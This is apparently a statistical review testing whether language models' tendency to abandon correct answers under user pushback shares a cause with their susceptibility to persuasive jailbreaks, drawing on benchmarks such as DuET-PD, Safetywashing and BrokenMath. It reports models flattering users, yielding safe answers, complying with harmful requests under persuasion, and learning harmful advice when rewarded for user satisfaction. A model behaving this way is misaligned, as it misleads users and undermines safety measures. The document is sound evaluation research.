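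r(x, y without z) = [r(x, y) − r(x, z) × r(y, z)] ÷ √[(1 − r(x, z)²) × (1 − r(y, z)²)]

Let x be the flip rate, y the persuasive attack success rate and z a measure of ability. Suppose the two failure rates correlate at 0.42, while ability correlates at −0.6 with the flip rate and −0.7 with the attack success rate. The numerator of the partial correlation is then 0.42 − (−0.6)(−0.7) = 0, so ability accounts for the entire link. If the weaknesses are separate, the partial correlation in real data should be near zero after also controlling for differences in refusal training.

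A raw correlation of zero would not be enough to show that the weaknesses are separate. Zeng and colleagues suspected that more capable models respond more to persuasion. If ability correlated at −0.6 with the flip rate but +0.5 with the attack success rate, adjusting for ability would raise the correlation from zero to 0.43, which would favour a shared weakness. Both tests would also have to rank models consistently when repeated, or noise alone could bring the correlation close to zero.

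If the two weaknesses are separate, the flip rate should also predict the success of persuasive jailbreaks no better than it predicts the success of encoded ones, because a model's tendency to defer to users would have no special connection with either.

Finally, if the weaknesses are separate, it should be possible to change each one alone. Extra refusal training should make persuasive jailbreaks less successful without changing the flip rate, but that result would also be consistent with a shared weakness. Reducing capitulation would be a more informative test. If researchers trained or steered a model to keep its correct answers under pushback, the same persuasive appeals should still overcome its refusals just as often.

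## The same models under the same persuasion, on facts and on safety

DuET-PD, which Tan and colleagues ran on nine models in 2025, comes closest to a direct test of these predictions. It tests each model on both facts and safety, although the safety half is a quiz rather than a set of harmful requests.

### How DuET-PD works

DuET-PD has 2,246 multiple-choice questions. The 1,300 factual ones come from MMLU-Pro, which has hard questions in subjects such as law, physics and psychology. The other 946 come from SALAD-Bench, a safety benchmark, and each has exactly one safe option. One safety question asks how to open a bank account under a false identity. Two options suggest ways to do it, and the third, which counts as correct, recommends seeing a financial adviser.

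A model first answers each question without any pressure. If it is right, a simulated user argues for a wrong option over three turns. If it is wrong, the user argues for the right option, which tests whether the model accepts valid corrections. Every message opens by asserting that a different option is correct. Six versions each add one kind of appeal: to evidence, logic, an expert, an authority, positive emotion or negative emotion. A seventh only repeats the assertion. After each turn, the researchers check the model's answer outside the recorded conversation, as Xu and colleagues did.

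GPT-4o-mini, one of the nine models tested, picked a plausible wrong option for most questions and wrote most of the appeals. In an automatic check, 2.8% of the safety appeals failed to argue for their intended option, compared with 0.3% of the factual ones. Tan and colleagues had other models rewrite the failures and edited fewer than 100 by hand. Nobody rated how persuasive the appeals were, so the arguments for unsafe options may have been weaker than the arguments for wrong facts. That would lower the average flip rate on safety, but it would not explain why the models rank in a similar order in both domains.

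### Nine models, two flip rates

Tan and colleagues kept half of the questions for training experiments and tested the models on the other half, 650 about facts and 472 about safety. The table lists the models from lowest to highest factual flip rate. Each flip rate is the average over the seven versions after three turns of misleading persuasion.

| Model | Facts: correct at first (%) | Facts: flip rate (%) | Safety: correct at first (%) | Safety: flip rate (%) |
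|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 55.85 | 51.08 | 85.17 | 12.47 |
| Qwen2-7B | 40.00 | 67.75 | 54.45 | 44.08 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 43.08 | 71.28 | 75.21 | 24.35 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.2 | 24.15 | 73.34 | 54.66 | 45.57 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 31.54 | 83.07 | 71.82 | 66.50 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 41.54 | 85.77 | 74.58 | 26.58 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 39.69 | 89.70 | 69.92 | 75.06 |
| Llama-3-8B | 36.46 | 95.18 | 75.42 | 80.58 |
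| Llama-3.1-8B | 37.38 | 96.65 | 72.03 | 94.16 |
| Average | 38.85 | 79.31 | 70.36 | 52.15 |

All nine models gave up safe answers less often than they gave up correct facts. The gap was 2.5 percentage points for Llama-3.1-8B, which gave up nearly all of both, and 59 points for Gemma-2-9B.

Tan and colleagues do not report a correlation between the two flip rates, so the coefficients here were calculated for this report from their table. The Pearson coefficient is 0.83. The squared rank differences add up to 16, so the Spearman coefficient is ρ = 1 − (6 × 16) ÷ (9 × 80) = 0.87. Models that flipped more often on facts also tended to flip more often on safety, as the shared-weakness view predicts.

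Nine models make a small sample, and a 95% confidence interval shows how uncertain the coefficient is. If researchers could repeat the study many times with fresh samples of models, about 95% of the intervals calculated this way would contain the true correlation. The usual method first transforms r onto a scale where its error is roughly symmetrical:

z = ½ × ln[(1 + r) ÷ (1 − r)]

Fisher's transformation converts r = 0.83 to z = 1.19. The standard error of z is 1 ÷ √(n − 3), or 0.41 for nine models. A range of 1.96 standard errors either side runs from 0.39 to 1.99, which converts back to correlations between 0.37 and 0.96. If the nine models count as independent, these data make it unlikely that there is no link, but the true link could be modest or almost perfect.

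The result depends on the two OpenAI models, which have the lowest flip rates on safety. Without them, r falls to 0.71 and the interval widens to between −0.10 and 0.95. That correlation is still high, but seven models are too few to rule out zero.

### Ability and readiness to agree

General ability is the obvious rival explanation. The table offers a rough measure of it in the share of MMLU-Pro questions that each model answered correctly before any pressure. This share correlates at −0.50 with the factual flip rate and at −0.51 with the safety flip rate, so abler models held firmer on both. The partial correlation between the two flip rates, with ability held fixed, is

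[0.83 − (−0.50)(−0.51)] ÷ √[(1 − 0.50²) × (1 − 0.51²)] = 0.77

The interval runs from 0.15 to 0.96. Ability, measured this way, accounts for little of the link. But six of the nine models scored between 36% and 44%, so the adjustment depends heavily on GPT-4o at the top and the two Mistral models at the bottom. The result might differ in a sample with a wider spread of ability.

The correlation could arise without any special tendency to please users, because models may adopt whatever answer the latest message asserts. Models that gave up correct facts more readily also accepted valid corrections of wrong ones more readily (r = 0.85 across the nine models, and 0.59 for the safety questions). On the seven open models, bare repetition worked about as well as argument, with an average flip rate of 76.0% across both domains. Appeals to evidence, logic, experts and authority had flip rates between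 73.4% and 76.0%, and emotional appeals only about 66%. On the two OpenAI models, evidence raised the flip rate from 32.2% to 40.9%, while emotional appeals added about two points.

The same models are easy to persuade on both facts and safety, so the results support a shared weakness in that broad sense. Emotional appeals had only a weak effect, as in Xu and colleagues' tests, which counts against eagerness to please as the reason.

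### Gemma and the newer releases

Gemma-2-9B is the clearest exception. It gave up 85.77% of its correct facts but only 26.58% of its safe answers, compared with the 68% predicted by a straight line fitted to the other eight models. Excluding Gemma raises the correlation to 0.96, but there is no good reason to exclude it, because a developer screening for safety problems with trivia questions would have badly misjudged this model.

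Before any pressure, Gemma chose the safe option on 74.58% of the safety questions, and Llama-3-8B did so on 75.42%. Persuasion then overturned 27% of Gemma's safe answers and 81% of Llama's. Across all nine models, the initial share of safe answers is almost unrelated to the flip rate on safety (r = −0.17). However, that share shows only which option a model prefers, not how strongly. The flip rates are therefore consistent with two explanations. Gemma may be as easy to push as its neighbours in the table but start with a much stronger preference for safe answers, which would fit the idea of one shared weakness, or it may have a separate and better-trained defence on safety.

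No model showed the opposite combination of firm facts and weak safety. GPT-4o had the lowest factual flip rate and was also the hardest to move on safety. In this small group, a high factual flip rate was a poor guide to safety, as Gemma's results show.

Comparing successive releases from the same developer removes some of the differences between companies. The table has three such pairs, and in each the newer model was worse in both domains.

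| Older → newer release | Change on facts (points) | Change on safety (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B → Llama-3.1-8B | +1.5 | +13.6 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.2 → v0.3 | +9.7 | +20.9 |
| Qwen2-7B → Qwen2.5-7B | +22.0 | +31.0 |

The increases also rank in the same order in both columns. Tan and colleagues suggest that heavier preference training may have made the newer models more agreeable, but they did not test this, and a new release also changes the training data and much else. If the two flip rates rose or fell independently, they would still move in the same direction in all three pairs one time in eight.

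### Why nine models are too few

Each flip rate in the table is fairly precise because it is based on at least 157 factual or 257 safety questions, each tried with seven kinds of message. The uncertainty comes from the number of models, so more questions would not reduce it.

Statistical power is the chance that a study will detect a correlation that really exists. The number of independent models needed for 80% power, at the usual 5% significance level, is approximately

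n = 3 + [(1.96 + 0.84) ÷ z]²

where z is the transformed value of the true correlation. A true correlation of 0.5 has z = 0.55 and needs about 29 models. A correlation of 0.3 needs about 85. With nine models, the true correlation would have to be about 0.82 for the study to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

The small sample may also have inflated the correlation of 0.83. With nine models, a coefficient must exceed about 0.67 to be statistically significant, so if the true correlation were 0.5, any significant result would overstate it.

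The calculation also wrongly assumes that the nine models are independent. They come from five developers, and successive models from one developer tend to share data and training methods. Averaging each developer's models leaves five data points, with a correlation of 0.73 and an interval from −0.42 to 0.98. That interval includes zero, so by this stricter calculation DuET-PD does not establish a link.

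*Conduct Under Pressure* (Parikh, 2026) tested a larger sample of 60 models from 13 developers in scripted conversations where a user insists, begs or flatters. In a second set of six scenes, the developer accounted for 44% of the variation in how often models gave in, compared with an average of about 16% when the developers' names were shuffled at random. Much of that difference came from one scene, about a student leaving nursing school, and the effect was not statistically significant in the first set of three scenes. Even so, researchers will usually learn less from adding a fifth Llama model to a study than from adding the first model from a new company.

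### Choosing an unsafe option is not carrying out a harmful request

DuET-PD also has a weakness that a larger sample would not fix. A model that switches to an unsafe option only picks a letter, and the harmful text is already in the question. In a persuasive jailbreak, the model has to write the harmful content itself.

The wording also makes the two domains more alike. In both, the user asserts that some option is the correct answer, so a safety question becomes a dispute about which answer is right. A model could accept that an option is the expected answer to a quiz and still refuse to act on it. The shared format probably inflates the correlation, since a model that tends to copy the last letter it was given will flip in both domains. The true correlation between factual flip rates and jailbreak success is therefore likely to be lower than 0.83.

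GPT-4o-mini, one of the nine models, gave up only 24.35% of its safe answers in the quiz, but in the first Wharton study, ordinary persuasion raised its compliance with objectionable requests to 72.0%. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the Wharton requests included one for a mere insult. Even so, they show that persuasion can get past a model's refusals even when the model has a low flip rate on safety questions.

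### Newer joint measurements

The models in DuET-PD date from 2023 and 2024, but Tang and colleagues ran their SPINE benchmark on four commercial models from 2026. The table shows the percentage of questions, out of 100 of each kind, on which each model endorsed the simulated user's claim within 25 turns.

| Model | False facts (%) | Stereotypes (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97 | 62 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 92 | 55 |
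| Claude Sonnet 5 | 74 | 21 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 65 | 20 |

The four models rank in the same order in both columns, which would happen by chance one time in 24. Claude and GPT differ by only one question on stereotypes, so the results mainly separate two models that gave in often from two that gave in less. The factual column also includes the 2% to 8% of questions on which the model's first reply didn't state the correct position. Claude Sonnet 5 judged all the conversations, including its own, though its verdicts matched a human's on 88 of 100 sampled replies.

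Two small open models from the same study fit the pattern less well. Olmo3-7b-Instruct and Olmo3-7b-Think share a base model, but only Think reasons before it answers. They gave in almost equally often on facts (90% and 88%), but on stereotypes Think gave in 62% of the time and Instruct 44%. Evidently, different training after the base model can change the rate on stereotypes by 18 points while barely changing the rate on facts.

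Tang and colleagues also found more evidence of a wish to please than Tan and colleagues did. Emotional appeals weakened the model's position in 44.3% of the turns that used them, more than any other tactic. But the simulated user chose its tactics during the conversation, so emotional appeals may have come when the model was already wavering. Where the models' written reasoning was visible, it still contained the correct position in 50% to 89% of the replies where they gave in, so in those cases the models had not forgotten the right answer or been argued out of it.

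A second small comparison shows a weaker link. *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?* (Huang, Kwak and An, 2026) tested four kinds of appeal on six models, with hidden checks after each turn. The questions covered general facts, medical research and whether a social media post was hateful. Resistance on general facts correlates at 0.92 with resistance on medical questions, but at only 0.59 with resistance on the social media posts (again a new calculation from the published scores). With only six models, the interval for the second figure runs from −0.43 to 0.95. Llama 3.3-70B kept its position on 45.3% of the general facts and 7.2% of the posts, while Mistral 7B kept its position on 8.9% of the facts and 45.5% of the posts. The scores also somewhat overstate the resistance of weak models, because an answer that was wrong from the start counts as one that persuasion did not overturn.

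Keough reports a correlation of 0.36 between sycophancy and failure to refuse in Gemini models. The data points appear to be single responses rather than models, so the correlation measures only whether the two failures tend to occur in the same response. The same judges scored each response for both, so a bad impression of one could have affected the score for the other.

Parikh's study has enough models for a proper test and includes requests that a model should refuse, such as writing a doctor's note for a sick day the user did not take. It reports no correlation between facts and refusals. Only two of the nine scenes concern facts, and each model went through each scene twice, so a model's factual score would rest on four conversations at most. The refusal scenes also measure something other than persuasion, because when a model wrote the false note, 94% of the time it did so in its first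 reply, before the user had begun to plead.

*Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (Wang, Yu and Zhang, 2026) comes close to this comparison. It measured how well nine models refuse harmful requests and how well they resist a user's rebuttals, with 40 attempts at every item. But it placed the two abilities on separate scales and left combining them for later work. It also used a catalogue of 397 jailbreak components for the refusal items but persuasion strategies for the factual ones, so the models did not face the same pressure on both.

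Many current models hardly ever give up a simple fact, which creates a new difficulty in comparing them. Celebi and colleagues found that GPT-5 followed a false claim from an authority 4% of the time, compared with 94% for a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters. Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Sycophancy Score*, pressed eight recent models with reasoning switched off, using plain repetition, fallacies and emotional framings. The models adopted the user's wrong answer on easily checked facts in 1.3% of conversations, and all eight had rates so close to zero that ranking them would mean little. On contested political questions, where developers train models to stay neutral, the same eight ranged from 0.4% for Grok-4.3 to 51.4% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

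Models that look identical on easy facts can therefore differ widely in trained restraint. This does not show that susceptibility to pressure is unrelated across facts and safety, because a model that is certain of a fact will not give it up however much a user insists. Harder questions separate the models better, but the models are also less certain of the answers. On difficult logic puzzles, the eight models gave in 3.5% of the time on puzzles they could reliably solve and 35.5% of the time on those they could not. In DuET-PD, the models began with the right answer to between 24% and 56% of the factual questions. Many of those answers were probably uncertain or lucky, and giving up a guess when a user sounds certain is a less serious failing than giving up something the model knows.

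## What separate sycophancy and jailbreak benchmarks show

Few studies use the same kind of pressure to test the same models on both facts and safety, but many models have scores on both a sycophancy benchmark and a jailbreak benchmark. Correlating those scores covers more models, but the comparison is less direct because the two benchmarks apply different pressure and define failure differently.

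### Twenty-six chat models

*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) tested 26 open chat models on a wide range of safety benchmarks to find out how many of the benchmarks mostly measure general ability. One benchmark measured sycophancy and three measured jailbreaking. The models ranged in size from Qwen1.5-0.5B to Mixtral 8x22B, and newer releases have long since overtaken them.

The sycophancy test checks whether a model repeats its user's stated opinion. The user never disputes an answer and the model has no correct fact to abandon, so the score is not a flip rate. The difference may matter because Baez and colleagues found that giving in on opinions and giving in on facts looked fairly separate inside Llama 3.1 8B.

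All three jailbreak tests use behaviours from HarmBench, a list of 410 that break laws or social norms. One test uses prompts that people wrote and shared, another (TAP) uses prompts that an attacking model wrote and refined in ordinary language, and the last (GCG) adds a string of odd text to the request. None of the tests isolates persuasion, though TAP probably comes closest because its prompts can contain an argument.

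Ren and colleagues measured each model's ability with 12 benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning. They put the results on a common scale and combined them into one ability score, weighted so that the models differed as much as possible. This score captured 71% of the variation among the chat models. They calculated its Spearman correlation with every safety test, scoring the tests so that higher meant safer. The table reverses the signs, so a positive figure means that more capable models tended to fail more often. The 27 base models are a separate group, trained only to predict text.

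| Test | Base models | Chat models |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating the user's opinion | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| Harmful requests without a jailbreak | 0.66 | 0.18 |
| Jailbreaks written by people | 0.79 | 0.31 |
| Jailbreaks written by a model (TAP) | 0.79 | 0.43 |
| Strings of odd text (GCG) | 0.62 | 0.28 |

More capable base models fulfilled more harmful requests, probably because they had more harmful information to provide. In the same study, more capable models also scored much higher on tests of hazardous knowledge. Among chat models, which developers train to refuse, the link between capability and harmful answers is much weaker, while the link between capability and sycophancy is unchanged. We would expect this if refusal came from separate training that varied between developers and had little effect on sycophancy.

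The chat figures are too imprecise to rank the attacks. The 95% interval for TAP runs from about 0.05 to 0.70, which includes the values for the other two.

### The missing coefficient

Ren and colleagues compare each safety test with ability, but they do not print the correlation between sycophancy and jailbreaking. Their published figures rule out very little. A partial correlation must lie between −1 and 1, and rearranging its formula gives the limits for the correlation between two scores, x and y, when we know how each correlates with a third score, z:

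r(x, z) × r(y, z) ± √[(1 − r(x, z)²) × (1 − r(y, z)²)]

For sycophancy and TAP, with ability as z, this gives 0.29 ± 0.67, so the correlation could be anywhere from −0.39 to 0.96. Ability alone would produce the midpoint, 0.29. A correlation of about 0.3 in these models would therefore be no evidence of a shared weakness.

Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026), in *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, reused the same data to correlate nine of the safety tests with one another. The three jailbreak tests were clearly correlated with each other, so they averaged them into one score. Many of the other pairs had very low correlations. They don't give the correlation between sycophancy and jailbreaking in the text.

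Models that resisted strings of odd text also tended to resist attacks written in ordinary language. General strength of refusal would explain this better than differences in agreeableness, because odd text doesn't appeal to a model's tendency to please people. The agreeableness theory predicts that sycophancy is more closely related to attacks that make such an appeal than to odd strings. These tests can't check that prediction, because the models rank in nearly the same order on both kinds of attack.

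### Which score predicted learned harm

In another experiment, which bears more directly on pleasing users, Eshuijs and colleagues trained 11 of the chat models (0.5 to 14 billion parameters) further by reinforcement learning. Another model played the user and rated how satisfied that user would be with each reply. Half of the simulated users would be happiest with a harmful answer, and the other half were more open to good advice.

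In an environment called Action Advice, some users wanted encouragement to start something harmful. For example, an aspiring fashion model asked whether to take up smoking to stay thin. The language model being trained could earn a good rating by encouraging the plan, but warmth and attentive questions also raised ratings, so it did not have to encourage harm to be rewarded. The researchers measured how much more each language model encouraged harm when users wanted validation than when they were cautious.

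They then checked which benchmark scores from before this training had predicted the result. On both benchmarks, higher scores meant safer models. In Action Advice, the sycophancy score correlated with learned harm at −0.87, meaning that more sycophantic models learned to do more harm, while the jailbreak score correlated at +0.07. The table below again reverses the two safety scores, so positive figures mean that models with less safe scores did worse.

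| Correlation with learned harm | Action Advice | Political questions | Therapy Talk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 0.87 | 0.57 | −0.31 |
| Vulnerability to jailbreaks | −0.07 | −0.21 | 0.09 |
| General ability | 0.90 | 0.76 | −0.63 |

The jailbreak score did not predict harm in any of the three environments. The sycophancy score was a statistically significant predictor only in Action Advice. It was not significant for the political questions, even though the harm learned there, siding with the user's ideology, is itself a form of sycophancy. The Therapy Talk prompt gave the model the role of a life coach and explicitly described some users as insecure and easily persuaded. Larger models did less harm in that environment.

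Eshuijs and colleagues suspect that the sycophancy test worked in Action Advice because the model had to infer what users wanted to hear from their writing style. To check, they changed Action Advice step by step to resemble Therapy Talk. The correlations approached those of Therapy Talk only after they had added the therapist's role and the user descriptions and also removed the differences in writing style. So the test seems to measure how readily a model detects and follows a user's wishes, a tendency that can produce harmful advice when training rewards user satisfaction.

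This is some of the better evidence that a tendency to please can lead to harm, but the models were not giving up a refusal under pressure. Their sycophancy benchmark scores predicted harmful advice after the extra training, but did not significantly predict it before (p = 0.63 in Action Advice).

Ability is a serious alternative explanation because it predicted the harm in Action Advice slightly better than sycophancy did. How much of the link between sycophancy and learned harm remains after adjusting for ability depends on how strongly sycophancy and ability correlate in these 11 models. If they correlate at 0.67, as in the full set of 26, the partial correlation between sycophancy and learned harm is still 0.83. If they correlate at 0.90, it falls to 0.32. A correlation of 0.90 is plausible here because the largest model has 28 times as many parameters as the smallest.

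The experiment also narrows the range for the missing coefficient. Sycophancy tracked harm in Action Advice very closely and vulnerability to jailbreaks did not track it at all, so the two can't be strongly correlated with each other. With learned harm as z, the limits are

(0.87)(−0.07) ± √[(1 − 0.87²) × (1 − 0.07²)] = −0.06 ± 0.49

The correlation between sycophancy and vulnerability to jailbreaks therefore can't exceed about 0.43 in these 11 models. Applying the same formula to a second published measure, which compares how well the models served the two kinds of user, gives a lower limit of about −0.37. The rank correlation between facts and safety in DuET-PD was 0.87, about twice the upper limit here.

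Part of that gap must come from the tests. DuET-PD used the same format and the same appeals for both domains, while the sycophancy benchmarks here measure whether models repeat an opinion and the jailbreak benchmarks use attacks that mostly don't rely on persuasion. The limit also applies only to these 11 models. With so few, even a coefficient of 0.43 would be compatible with a true correlation of about 0.8 among models in general.

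### Ability can push sycophancy either way

Among Ren and colleagues' chat models, the more capable ones were more sycophantic, but Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev (2026) found the reverse in mathematics in *BrokenMath*. They had GPT-5-mini turn problems from 2025 competitions into plausible but false statements, which an International Mathematical Olympiad medallist then refined. They asked 11 models to prove the 501 false statements and counted a model as sycophantic if it produced a "proof" without noticing the flaw.

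They also tested the models on the original problems. The last column of the table covers only proof problems whose true version the model had proved.

| Model | Original problems solved (%) | False statements "proved" (%) | Same, where it had proved the original (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 58.3 | 28.5 | 20.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 64.7 | 33.1 | 32.2 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 50.4 | 33.5 | 41.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48.5 | 37.1 | 33.3 |
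| Grok 4 Fast | 51.7 | 39.6 | 34.0 |
| Grok 4 | 47.1 | 43.0 | 41.0 |
| o4-mini | 44.1 | 46.3 | 37.1 |
| Qwen3-4B | 33.6 | 55.5 | 43.8 |
| R1-Qwen3-8B | 32.5 | 56.1 | 47.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 37.9 | 64.9 | 55.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 48.7 | 70.1 | 57.3 |

In the first two columns of figures, abler models were less sycophantic, with a Pearson correlation of −0.68 (interval −0.91 to −0.14). Without DeepSeek-V3.1, the main exception, the correlation is −0.88. Ren and colleagues report a similar correlation between sycophancy and ability, −66.8%, but theirs means that abler models were more sycophantic, because they gave safer models higher scores, whereas Petrov and colleagues' column counts failures.

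In one test, a model can repeat a user's political opinion just by picking up what the user thinks, and a more capable model may do that better. In the other, it has to spot the error in a false theorem to reject it. All 11 models accepted false statements more often when they had failed to prove the original statement, and GPT-5's rate rose from 20.8% to 47.2%.

Knowledge is only part of the explanation. More capable models also did better on problems whose original versions they had proved, where the correlation between ability and sycophancy was still about −0.62. Petrov and colleagues found that Qwen3-4B, one of the weakest models, could disprove the great majority of the false statements when asked to, but accepted more than half of them when the user presented them as true.

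The models' age may also matter. Ren and colleagues tested chat models from 2024 and earlier, while Petrov and colleagues tested newer ones at maximum reasoning settings. Keough found a third pattern in an audit of Gemini. Between Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview, the score on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, rose from 62.1% to 91.9%, but average sycophancy hardly changed, at 1.43 and 1.42 on the five-point scale.

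A capitulation test probably behaves more like BrokenMath than like the opinion test, because a model that knows a fact well is harder to talk out of it. In DuET-PD, abler models did give up fewer correct facts. That makes the choice of benchmark decisive for any raw correlation with jailbreaking. Suppose that vulnerability to jailbreaks correlates at 0.43 with ability, as TAP did among the chat models. With no shared weakness at all, ability would then produce these correlations:

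- opinion test and jailbreaks: 0.67 × 0.43 = 0.29
- false theorems and jailbreaks: −0.68 × 0.43 = −0.29

Two researchers would reach opposite conclusions about whether sycophantic models are easier or harder to jailbreak, and both would be measuring ability. The figures come from different sets of models, so they only illustrate the problem, but they show that a raw correlation between published leaderboards is little evidence for or against a shared weakness until someone adjusts it for ability, measured on the same models.

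On BrokenMath, models' performance on the 318 problems that call for a proof correlated only weakly with their performance on the 183 that call for a final answer. If sycophancy scores from two parts of one mathematics benchmark rank models differently, we should not expect either score to correlate strongly with scores on a jailbreak test.

### The Gemini audit

Keough's correlation of 0.36 between sycophancy and compliance comes from 8,830 responses to 350 prompts. Each of the eight Gemini versions answered the prompts under three conditions: with no extra instruction, with a short instruction to put truth before agreement, and with a longer procedure for checking the user's claims.

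Responses to the same prompt resemble each other, and Keough estimates that the 8,830 responses carry about as much information as 1,716 independent ones. That is still plenty to distinguish a correlation of 0.36 from zero, but it is harder to determine what produced the correlation.

The added instructions may be one source of the correlation between sycophancy and compliance. The short instruction cut average sycophancy from 2.21 to 1.16 and raised the share of responses that refused or corrected the user from 87.7% to 99.9%. Because the instruction lowered both sycophancy and compliance, pooling responses with and without it creates a positive correlation even if the two are unrelated within each condition.

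The prompts also limit what the correlation shows about jailbreaks. According to Keough, only two of the seven categories ask for a harmful act. In the other five, users want things like praise for their intelligence or approval of a lifestyle. A model that lavishly praises such a user is both complying and flattering, which produces a correlation unrelated to jailbreaks. None of the prompts was a systematic attempt to argue a model out of a refusal.

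The main judge, Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview, gave both scores in one pass. Three other judges, each scoring a sample of 1,200 responses, produced correlations between the two scores of 0.23 to 0.41, so the link does not depend on that one model. However, its size depends heavily on the judge. On 73 responses that people also rated, the two scores correlated at 0.71 when people gave them and at 0.07 when the main judge did.

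Eight models from one developer could not settle the question across models even with perfect scoring, but changes between generations give a hint. Gemini 2.5 was the most sycophantic of the three generations. Compared with Gemini 2.0, it refused or corrected users less often when they demanded praise (79.9% of responses, down from 90.0%) and slightly less often when they proposed something unethical (93.1%, down from 95.7%). In Gemini 3.0, the first rate partly recovered, to 86.6%, and the second fully recovered, to 95.8%. The two failures rose and fell together, but the initial drop was only about a quarter as large for unethical proposals. This would fit either a weak link between the failures or a strong link that refusal training mostly hides, and three generations are far too few to tell which.

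### Leading models tested for misuse and sycophancy

Developers' own safety evaluations often cover both failures, so they are a natural place to look for paired scores on leading models. In 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI published a joint evaluation of their public models. According to Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025), it used simulated scenarios to test misuse, sycophancy, sabotage and self-preservation. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 was the most robust. OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini helped with misuse more readily, for example by explaining in detail how to make drugs.

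A ranking on misuse does not show whether the same models were also the most sycophantic. It does add a caution about GPT-4o, which was the firmest of the nine models in DuET-PD on both facts and safety. GPT-4o resisted pushes towards the unsafe option in that quiz but evidently still helped with misuse in a longer scenario. The gap between o3 and o4-mini also shows how much models from one company can differ, since both are reasoning models that OpenAI released at about the same time.

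### Predicting jailbreaks from ordinary behaviour

In *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models*, Helm, Liu and Yang (2026) tested on 79 models whether a model's answers to harmless questions reveal how easy it is to jailbreak. If they do, a trivia test with pushback might too.

They sent the same prompts to every model and converted each response into a list of numbers that represents its content, so that similar responses get similar numbers. The distance between two models is then

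distance = √[Σ(difference between their responses to a prompt)² ÷ number of prompts]

They used these distances to build a map on which models that respond alike are close together. They then predicted how often jailbreaks would succeed against a new model by using the known attack success rates of its five nearest neighbours on the map.

Prompts from every category predicted jailbreak success better than guessing the average for all models. Prompts from most categories also beat the average for other models from the same developer, so the map captures more than which developer made a model. Harmless prompts predicted jailbreak success about as well as prompts from the typical harmful category. Helm and colleagues take this as a sign that the map reflects a model's general behaviour rather than its weakness on particular topics.

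This result makes it more plausible, but does not show, that a flip rate carries information about jailbreaks. The method uses everything in a model's responses, including its tone and how readily it declines, and agreeableness may contribute little. The harmless prompts came from a collection of jailbreak conversations, so they may have looked more suspicious than ordinary trivia. The map was also most useful when data were scarce. A combined prediction based on a single prompt gave 17% of the weight to the outcome of that jailbreak attempt and the rest to the map. With 50 prompts, it gave 84% to the observed outcomes.

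Helm and colleagues then repeated the analysis with one small model, Google's Gemma 3 4B, under 100 different system prompts (the standing instructions a company gives a model). The share of attacks that succeeded ranged from 22% to 80%, so a benchmark score depends on the system prompt as well as the model. If one laboratory measures a flip rate under one system prompt and another measures attack success under a different one, the difference in prompts alone could hide a real link between the two failures or create a false one.

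## Why flip rates and attack success rates are hard to compare

Flip rates and attack success rates are both percentages that measure how often a model gives way. They are hard to compare because of system prompts, and also because testers usually measure them in different ways.

| | Flip rate | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Starting condition | The model has answered correctly | Often none, since the attack may open the conversation |
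| Denominator | Initially correct answers | All harmful requests on the list |
| Pressure | Usually a fixed script | Often an attacker who adapts and retries |
| Scoring | Often an exact match with the right answer | Usually a judge |
| Limits of the scale | Many current models score near 0% on easy facts | Many models score near 100% after enough attempts |
| Filters outside the model | Rarely matter | Can block the request or the reply |

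### Correct answers and first refusals

A flip rate counts only answers that were right at the start, but the usual attack success rate includes harmful requests that the model would have fulfilled without an attack. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) gave three small open models 50 harmful requests without any attack. By one scoring procedure, Vicuna-7B fulfilled 24% of them, while Llama 2 7B and Qwen3-8B fulfilled none.

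Some of this plain compliance is not a safety failure. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a list of 160 supposedly harmful requests, of which models fulfilled 31% to 52% when asked plainly. They judged only one of the ten requests about political activities to be a clear violation of OpenAI's policy. Newer models also still fulfil a few requests from another common list, and *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) suggests this may be because some entries no longer break current safety policies.

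An invented example shows how much the starting point matters. Two models each receive 100 harmful requests, first plainly and then with persuasion.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Fulfilled when asked plainly | 30 | 5 |
| Fulfilled under persuasion | 44 | 33 |
| Raw ASR | 44% | 33% |
| Refused when asked plainly | 70 | 95 |
| Of those, fulfilled under persuasion | 14 (20%) | 28 (29%) |

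Model A has a higher raw attack success rate than model B, but model B has the higher rate when only the requests each model first refused are counted. This second measure is the closest match to a flip rate.

The last row is correct only if each model still fulfils, under persuasion, every request it fulfilled when asked plainly, which may not hold. An elaborate pretext can make an innocent-looking request seem suspicious, and a model that answers with some randomness may refuse the second time by chance. If persuasion made model A refuse 10 of the 30 requests it had fulfilled, then 24 of its 44 successes would come from the 70 it had refused, a rate of 34%, and it would again be the worse model. Testers can avoid this problem by recording the result for each request, but many papers publish only the totals.

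Even with those records, the two denominators contain different requests. Model A has already fulfilled the 30 it was least likely to refuse, so its remaining 70 are probably harder to obtain by persuasion than model B's 95. A fairer comparison would use only the requests that both models refused. Flip rates have the same weakness, because a more accurate model has harder questions in its denominator.

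### Ignorance and sycophancy

A correct first answer is weak evidence of knowledge, since a random guess among four options is right 25% of the time.

*Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) applies a stricter test, keeping a question only if the model answers it correctly both before and after the options are swapped. When the user then pushed back without giving any content, Gemma-2-9B flipped on 0.8% of the remaining questions, Mistral-7B-v0.3 on 10.7% and Llama-3.1-8B on 38.6%. In DuET-PD, the same three models had factual flip rates of 86%, 83% and 97%. DuET-PD's harder questions and three turns of argument probably explain much of why its rates are higher.

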